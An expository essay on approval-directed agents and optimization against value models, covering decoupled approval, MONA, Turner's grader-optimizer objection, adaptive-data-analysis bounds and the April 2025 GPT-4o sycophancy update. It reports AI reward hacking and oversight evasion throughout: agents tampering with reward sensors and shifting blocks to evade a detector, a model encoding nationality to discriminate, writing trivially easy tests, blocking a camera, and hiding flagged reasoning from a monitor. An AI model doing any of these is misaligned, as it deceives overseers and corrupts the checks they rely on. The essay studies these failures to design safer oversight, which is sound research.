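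Another exchange concerned whether Hugh should rate single actions or whole sequences of actions. A commenter imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate Hugh once for every possible course of action, with each simulated Hugh reading a description and setting a dial to show his approval. The search would surely find a description that brainwashes the simulated Hugh into turning the dial to its maximum. Christiano answered that this happens if the computer searches over whole sequences and asks Hugh to approve each one as a unit, whereas a search over individual actions has far fewer descriptions to try. He added that the danger lies in what the description does to Hugh, not in what the sequence does when Arthur carries it out. The charity would still end up with a plan chosen for reasons unrelated to water.

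A different commenter pointed out that Hugh can't say much about a small action like "move your foot over here", however long he thinks, unless he knows what it is for. It might be the first step toward releasing a virus. If Arthur explains its purpose, Hugh is in effect rating a plan again. The right size for an action is therefore a compromise, because Hugh can't judge actions that are too small and can be misled by ones that are too large.

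Christiano's longer-term answer is to make Hugh a better judge. Under iterated amplification, a person who can consult copies of the current agent oversees the training of the next one. The overseer would need to be only somewhat more capable than the process that proposes actions. Christiano acknowledged that even a weak process will eventually find actions on which Hugh performs poorly if it searches far enough, so amplification postpones the problem of strong selection but doesn't remove it.

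### Decoupled approval

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken, after that action has had a chance to corrupt the feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) introduces a training method that separates the action taken from the action evaluated. The agent samples an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out. It independently samples another action, $k$, from the same policy and asks the overseer to evaluate $k$. Training updates the policy using the overseer's approval of $k$.

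Suppose that carrying out $a$ adds an amount $c_a$ to any feedback, whichever action the question is about. If $\delta(k)$ is the true approval of $k$ and $\pi$ is the policy, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c_a)\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_a]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The right-hand side splits this way because $a$ and $k$ are independent. The last factor is always zero because a policy's probabilities sum to 1 however training changes them. The corruption therefore cancels on average. In Christiano's example, each question gets an extra 0.2 whenever the agent has taken X, but the increase is the same for questions about X and Y, so the policy still learns to prefer Y.

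Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent could reach a large apple, worth ten small ones, by standing on a sensor that unlocks a door. The simulation stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or carry to change the reading. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10. The approval came from a network they had trained earlier with the true rewards, so it was nearly perfect, but it did not penalize tampering.

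| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

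Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. Because approval already accounts for later consequences, each agent maximizes it one action at a time and has no reason to seek out the blocks. The agents without decoupling tampered only when their route to the apples took them past the blocks. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, leaving 6%. This matches the rate for the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from tampering, so it is probably accidental contact.

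They also tried using a trained detector to penalize tampering. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that trained against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The detector thus worked very well as an advisor but poorly as an optimization target. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes the general point that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with its objective. The researchers suggest using such a detector to decide whether to deploy a system.

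The guarantee depends on corruption affecting all questions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong an assumption for many real settings, because an action might raise the feedback only for questions about itself. The persuasive argument is one such action. Under decoupled training, $p$ becomes the policy's actual probability of presenting the argument, and the same calculation applies. The average update makes manipulation rarer if $p$ starts below 44% and more common if it starts above. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that the method can still work if such actions are rare enough at the start. They averaged results over only two runs, and their experiment leaves out Hugh's own mistakes because the approval was accurate by design.

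### Approval in place of observed outcomes

An agent can also mislead an overseer over several steps, with each step looking harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for this problem, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

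$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward in situation $s$ and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later on. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but the foresight in them has to come from the overseer.

They prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by persuading the rater that an action is a good idea. MONA doesn't decouple the action from the question, so it doesn't rule out choosing X over Y within a single step.

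The researchers tested the method in three settings, giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards:

- A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The first reward covered only whether the tests were valid and correct. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests, and its code did badly on separate, thorough ones. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.
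- The same model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It praised the finances of a Welsh teacher and questioned the same figures for an English one. With MONA, it scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
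- In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent should push one box into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the episode. An agent trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA, it didn't.

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval of a summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made from it. The model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the hidden discrimination returned. This supports Christiano's choice to have Hugh rate actions in advance, because once approval depends on what happened, an agent can again earn it by producing results that look good.

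Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits in a single step, such as code that checks for the known test inputs and prints the expected answers. They advise making each step as large as the overseer can accurately evaluate, the same compromise that Hugh faced over the size of an action. They also expect some loss of performance. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the risks are still limited and monitoring is enough.

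In a small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. Heath first checked the released data for a neural-network version of the grid world. After ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA with exact approval produced 0% hacking and 99.9% intended behavior. Heath then trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacked behavior, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

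This is weak evidence on whether a learned value model is safe to optimize. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to hack. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

### Turner's objection

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designs like Christiano's are misconceived. He describes systems with an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. If training succeeds in making the actor care only about high grades, the actor will look for whatever produces them, including mistakes in the grader. This holds whether the grader is supposed to reward diamonds, flowers or good government. In an essay with Garrett Baker, he compares such an actor to a child whose mother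 wants the child to work hard at school, but who cares about doing what she would evaluate as working hard rather than about working hard.

At first the two children behave alike. Then the evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans a little higher if they involve the teacher. If he is intelligent enough, he might find an argument, or even a strange pattern of scribbles, that she would rate far above any amount of work. The value-child may have other problems, but he has no reason to look for mistakes in her ratings.

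This objection differs from the tampering problem. The grader could be a hypothetical Hugh whom nobody can reach, and the actor would still search for descriptions that he would misjudge, so decoupled approval doesn't answer it. Turner estimated about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter. He expects the problem to be manageable for approval-directed agents with a small set of actions, because they search over actions and not over whole plans. If an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find seriously misleading ones.

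Turner proposes to use the grader only during training, to instill a direct concern for diamonds or hard work. A person who cares about working hard thinks of a few plans, discards those that don't involve working hard, and picks a good one, without searching for the plan that would impress them most. His objection doesn't directly apply to MONA, which uses approval as a training signal. But a trained system can end up exploiting the grader without aiming at high grades. In Wang's experiments with math problems, training alone led small models to produce more and more wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

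Rohin Shah, senior author of MONA, questioned the distinction in comments. Turner had written a program for an agent with direct values, which repeatedly modifies a plan and keeps the changes that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. Shah pointed out that this agent also chooses plans using a predictive model that can be wrong. Whether one design is safer then depends on how often each evaluator mistakes a bad plan for a good one, which the argument doesn't establish.

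Turner answered that the two agents would think of different plans. An agent that training has rewarded for high grades would learn to propose things like studying how the grader works, while an agent rewarded for making diamonds would mostly propose ways of making diamonds. Shah replied that the argument then depends on the agent's training history, and asked how a developer would instill exactly the right value. A child who learned to value challenging work, for instance, might enroll in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Turner thinks it is much harder to instill a concern for grades than for diamonds, and guessed that Shah thinks both are about equally hard. Shah still found the idea of a "grader-optimizer" too unclear to say which step of the argument he rejected.

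Another commenter imagined an AI that cares directly about diamonds and runs huge factories, where an efficiency gain of 0.001% is worth a great deal. It would have to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain, and the cheapest options would tend to be ones where its concept of a diamond is wrong. An agent with direct values can therefore run into the same trouble if it optimizes hard enough. Another reply noted that considering only two or three plans is not enough, because it matters how the agent arrived at them. The director has the same problem when each contractor has chosen its bid through a private search.

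Turner's point about motives remains a good one despite the replies, since an agent that looks for a grader's mistakes will find them sooner than one that finds them only by accident. But the replies also suggest that much of the safety of his alternative comes from the modest amount of search a person does.

### Imagined approval in people

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, defends the idea of approval-directed agents but rejects iterated amplification, which he thinks would not produce very powerful AI. He starts from a 2018 comparison by Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes the output of its utility function, a formula for how good things are, might edit the function to give a higher output. If the agent judges plans by its current function, that edit scores badly. Similarly, an agent that maximizes a person's future evaluation might brainwash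 the person, while one that judges plans by the person's present standards rejects the brainwashing.

Demski saw two difficulties. Hugh can't inspect the billions of plans a capable agent might consider, so a learned model has to rate them for him, and its ratings may differ from those he would give. The agent also depends on what Hugh understands. If it invents a technology and considers a step Hugh has never heard of, the model of Hugh has no basis for rating it.

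Byrnes thinks human pride shows that such a mind is possible. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest himself. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he would feel ashamed just considering a plan to trick Hugh into thinking him honest, because he would imagine what Hugh would think of the plan. The imagined Hugh judges the plan before Alex carries it out, which is the role Christiano gave to Hugh's rating.

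The analogy is good evidence that a capable mind can work this way at least some of the time. It is weaker evidence about strong optimization, because people consider only a few plans before they act and know little about the weak points of the people they imagine. Byrnes also acknowledges that other motives can outweigh Alex's pride. A commenter worried that nothing corrects an imagined judge who drifts away from what is good, since the admired person may be dead or fictional. Byrnes replied that he was offering a case to study and had no plan for building a safe AI from it.

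## When repeated advice becomes optimization

Approval-directed agents and limits on optimization are for designers who want a machine to search for good options. The charity's director could avoid the search and ask the value model only about plans her staff wrote. With three plans, she runs the low risks calculated earlier for best-of-3. But that calculation assumes the staff wrote the plans without regard to the model's scores, and after a few rounds of advice they will probably start taking the scores into account.

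### How plans come to depend on earlier scores

The earlier filter accepts 10% of the bad plans from a source where one plan in ten is good. Half of the plans it accepts are good, as long as the staff replace each rejected plan with an entirely new one. If they instead reword and resubmit the rejected plan, and each version gets an independent verdict with the same odds, a bad plan has a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts. If the staff never give up, every plan eventually passes, and the share of good plans among the accepted ones falls to one in ten, as if the director had no filter.

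*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which GPT-4o gave people personal advice and a filter checked each message. The filter was a small language model trained on the ratings of clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, and it separated safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy. The system replaced any message the filter flagged. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and found that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful. This was a safer way to use a filter because nobody adjusted GPT-4o to get past it. The filter's accuracy on test cases was therefore still a reasonable guide to how well it worked in the trial.

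The problem gets worse when the reviser uses the scores to decide what to change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model repeatedly edited essays using feedback from a language-model judge. The judge and human graders gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the edited essays much higher than people did. A second judge that gave the editor no feedback produced scores close to the human ones, so the revision process caused the gap. Some of the edits did help, since human scores also rose in some runs.

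A developer who keeps whichever version of a system the value model rates best can have the same problem without editing any answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that tested prompts for a system that wrote explanations, which a judge then graded. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer arrived at a prompt that put a fixed preamble full of them before every explanation. The preamble added nothing to the explanations, though it broke no rule.

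Training on outputs that passed the filter can turn very mild selection into strong selection. Suppose the overnight program writes plans in batches of three, the value model picks the best of each batch, and a developer retrains the program to write plans like the winners. As before, a first-round winner's rank among the original program's plans is below $t$ with probability $t^3$. In the second round every draw already has that distribution, so a winner ranks below $t$ with probability $(t^3)^3 = t^9$. After $k$ rounds, the probability is

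$$t^{\,3^k}$$

which is the formula for best-of-$3^k$. Ten rounds of best-of-3 therefore amount to best-of-59,049, about as much selection as in Gao and colleagues' longest best-of-$n$ runs. The value model never compared more than three plans at a time. Real retraining reproduces the winners imperfectly, so the buildup would be slower, and slower still for a charity whose staff simply imitate last year's approved plan.

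Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can weaken the monitor, because the model can learn to keep the same plans while leaving whatever the monitor flags out of its reasoning.

### How quickly a fixed test wears out

Statisticians know a closely related problem. A researcher usually sets aside part of the data, called a holdout set, to check a finished model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that this check is valid because the model doesn't depend on the holdout data. If the researcher adjusts the model after seeing the result and checks it on the same data again, the model starts to fit chance patterns in that sample. People often do this when they tune a model's settings or enter machine-learning competitions.

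This can happen to the value model itself. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 cases. On the full set of 54 cases, the same prompt agreed with the labels on 51.9%. If the 15 were among the 54, it agreed on only about 41% of the others.

When the charity's staff revise their plans, the value model serves as the holdout set. Its errors are fixed, and every score reveals a little about them. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, summarizes the general result that limiting the information revealed in earlier steps controls the bias in later ones. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound this bias for any procedure.

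In the charity's terms, the staff could submit any of $m$ possible plans. Plan $i$ has a fixed true value and an error $X_i$, the amount by which the model overrates it. The errors average 0, and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $T$ is the plan the staff end up with, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_T] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;X)}$$

where $I(T;X)$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of plan and the errors. The proof is short. Suppose that in the cases where the staff end up with plan $i$, its error averages $\Delta_i$ instead of 0. Shifting the average of such a quantity by $\Delta_i$ takes a KL divergence of at least $\Delta_i^2/2\sigma^2$ from its usual distribution. On average over the chosen plans, these divergences can't exceed $I(T;X)$, so the average of $\Delta_i^2$ is at most $2\sigma^2 I(T;X)$, and taking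 the square root gives the bound.

If the staff choose without information about the errors, the bound is zero. If they pick the top scorer of $m$ plans, the information is at most $\log m$ and the bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Picking at random from the top $m_0$, as a quantilizer does, lowers the bound to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(m/m_0)}$. Each yes-or-no answer adds at most one bit (0.69 nats) of information.

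Suppose a plan involves ten presentation choices that don't affect its true value, such as whether it opens with the budget or the villages. Each choice moves the score up or down by a random amount, and the total error has a standard deviation of 1. The staff submit a draft, then change one choice at a time and keep whichever version scores higher. After 11 submissions, they have found the highest-scoring of all 1,024 combinations. Its score is too high by 2.5 on average, although its true value is the same as the draft's. The ten comparisons revealed ten bits about the errors, and the bound on the average overestimate for ten bits is 3.7.

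If the staff had instead submitted 11 unrelated plans of equal true value, the top scorer would have been overrated by only 1.6. The gap widens with more questions. With 40 such choices and 41 submissions, the top scorer is overrated by 5.0, compared with about 2.2 for the best of 41 unrelated plans.

The director can slow this down by revealing less, for instance by returning only a pass or a fail, limiting resubmissions, or adding random noise to the scores. Russo and Zou prove, for normally distributed estimates, that with noise of the right size the error grows only like the fourth root of the number of questions, while with exact answers it can grow like the square root. Since the information from successive answers adds up, she can also set a limit on the total in advance and stop when she reaches it. Rejecting plans based on facts that carry no information about the model's errors,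 such as the lack of a groundwater survey, doesn't count toward this limit.

Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout along these lines. The analyst works freely on the training data but can check each finding against the holdout set only through a program. If the two sets agree closely, the program only confirms this, which reveals a single bit. Otherwise, it returns a number with noise added. The number of questions it can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

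They also give a simpler argument for short answers. If all the earlier answers fit into $k$ bits, only $2^k$ histories are possible. If a test gives a misleading result with probability $\beta$ on a question fixed in advance, the probability is at most $2^k\beta$ on a question that depends on those answers. For a test with a one-in-a-million error rate, the bound is about 0.1% after ten yes-or-no answers. After 20 it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

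These results are less reassuring for value models than for holdout sets because they depend on everything the proposer knows about the errors, whatever the source. A contractor with a private copy of the model can query it a million times, and a language model that writes plans may share the value model's blind spots before making any queries. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* found the essay problem more likely when the editor and the judge saw identical context. Russo and Zou's bound also assumes that errors average zero, and a bias toward long or flattering answers violates that assumption.

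### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest practical case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the version released on 25 April was sycophantic in harmful ways, validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, since they sometimes favor agreeable replies.

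Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong call.

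A thumbs-down on a single reply is useful advice that something probably went wrong. Once the ratings became part of the reward, training optimized for replies that earn a thumbs-up. The A/B tests could hardly expose the problem, because they also relied on thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The testers' impressions were a better check because training had not optimized for them. This account comes only from the company and doesn't include a measurement of how much the ratings contributed.

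OpenAI promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar bias in ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. On artificial prompts, even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred more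 harmful ones. Here, users' quick ratings differ from idealized approval in a consistent direction.

### Does the person still decide?

An advisor is supposed to leave the choice to someone else. If the director always adopts the plan that the model rates highest, the model's ratings in effect determine the choice. Even partial deference removes much of the protection that her own judgment provides. If she catches four in five of the model's mistakes when she judges plans herself, but defers to the model three times in four, she catches only one in five overall.

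People's stated reluctance to take moral advice from machines seems to concern the source much more than the advice, so it may not last once they use these systems. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed 642 people dilemmas from the *New York Times* ethics column. Among those who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% preferred to ask a human expert. Among those who also read GPT-4's answer and the columnist's, labeled by source, 53.2% preferred the columnist's. Without labels, 46.3% did.

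Luettgau and colleagues measured whether people act on GPT-4o's advice in a trial with 2,302 UK residents. Of those who had discussed a personal problem with it, 75.6% reported two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice, and more than 60% did so even when the advice was high-stakes. These are self-reports, and 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed advice, so the true effect of the advice is much smaller than 75.6%. Following it brought no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby chats.

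Moral judgments can also shift back and forth with the advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then chose how to divide wartime deaths between soldiers and civilians. After the assistant advised them to minimize total deaths, 48% changed their answer, with almost the same rate for robot and human advisors. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 93% of those cadets changed their answer again. The sample is small, and no group answered a second time without advice, so some of the changes may come from asking twice. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading a language model's counterarguments. That study didn't test human counterarguments, so it can't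 show that the model was more persuasive than a person.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one arguing from moral rules and the other from overall welfare. Each group moved toward its chatbot's view. The groups differed by 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations on the two moral scales right after the discussions, and still differed by 0.5 to 0.7 two weeks later. The charity's trustees may similarly come to approve of what a value model approves of if they often consult it. The model's measured accuracy would then rise even if it had not become any better at predicting the views they would have reached on their own.

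Wrong advice can be worse than none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning puzzles. When the assistant was wrong, people did worse than those without one, and consulting it made them more confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong advice also makes people less willing to admit they don't know. Its questions were designed so that the AI was almost always wrong, so it doesn't show what happens with an advisor that is usually right.

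The usual remedy for overreliance is to have people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), this reduces overreliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of it failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

### What good advice costs

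Suppose the director avoids all of these problems because her staff write without seeing scores and she thinks for herself. The value model still can't give her a plan better than the best one on her desk. With three plans, even a perfect judge gains only the 0.85 standard deviations from the earlier example. If all three plans are mediocre, the most she can learn from good advice is that they are mediocre.

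An advisor that filters plans also rejects some good ones, and probably not at random. If one good plan in twenty is unusual, a model that accepts 90% of good plans could be accepting 94% of the familiar ones and only 14% of the unusual ones. An unusual plan like the fog-collection proposal would then usually be rejected. If the best plans tend to be unusual, the charity loses far more than the 90% figure suggests.

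These losses are hard to notice because nobody carries out a good plan that the model rejects, so nobody learns what it would have achieved. When the model approves a bad plan, by contrast, the wells fail and somebody finds out. The staff may also stop proposing unusual plans once they see that the model never approves them. This narrows the range of options and gives the model even fewer chances to learn from its wrong rejections.

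### Collecting fresh judgments

The most direct answer to adaptive reuse is to ask people again about what the process now produces, as Marklund and colleagues suggest. If the trustees study a plan only after the staff have finished it, and the staff had no information about how the trustees might misjudge it, the trustees' errors can't have influenced the staff's choice of plan, so the information term in Russo and Zou's bound is zero.

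Having the trustees review the one plan the charity is about to adopt takes far fewer verdicts than testing the source. In the earlier example, certifying a search over a thousand plans took about 300,000 clean verdicts. If the trustees spend their month on the chosen plan, they examine the one the search was most likely to get wrong. They would easily notice a score that is 2.5 too high if their own errors are much smaller. The advantage disappears if the staff revise the plan after each rejection and keep resubmitting it, because the revisions then start to select for the trustees' mistakes.

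Updating the value model with new judgments helps only to a limited extent. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates several rounds of collecting new comparisons from a gold reward model, updating the reward model and training the policy again. Overoptimization shrank each round but never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from the base model in every round was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimization. Restarting also stops selection from accumulating the way it does when the overnight program learns from its own winners. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the simulation probably overstates how much new judgments help in practice.

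Fresh judgments also have to be the right kind. The thumbs ratings used in the GPT-4o update came from real ChatGPT users. More ratings would have made the reward signal a more accurate estimate of what users like in the moment, but would not have reduced the raters' own error, $H - V$ in the earlier notation. Reducing that error takes slower verdicts from better-informed people, which are expensive.

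If the charity's trustees have already seen the model's score for a plan, or have spent months taking its advice, their verdicts will partly reflect its output. They should therefore judge each plan before seeing its score, and perhaps some of them should not use the model at all. The trustees should also study a few plans that the model rejected, because otherwise its mistaken rejections will never appear in the training data.

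Judging first seems to help machine judges too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied language models trained on the approval of a judge that didn't have the right answers. The judge wrongly accepted 72% of incorrect answers, and training led to more such answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's, it wrongly accepted only 1.2%. The method works well when a question has one correct answer, which isn't true of choosing a spending plan. But a trustee who first writes down what a good plan for the district needs, including a test for arsenic, is more likely to notice when a persuasive plan leaves the test out.
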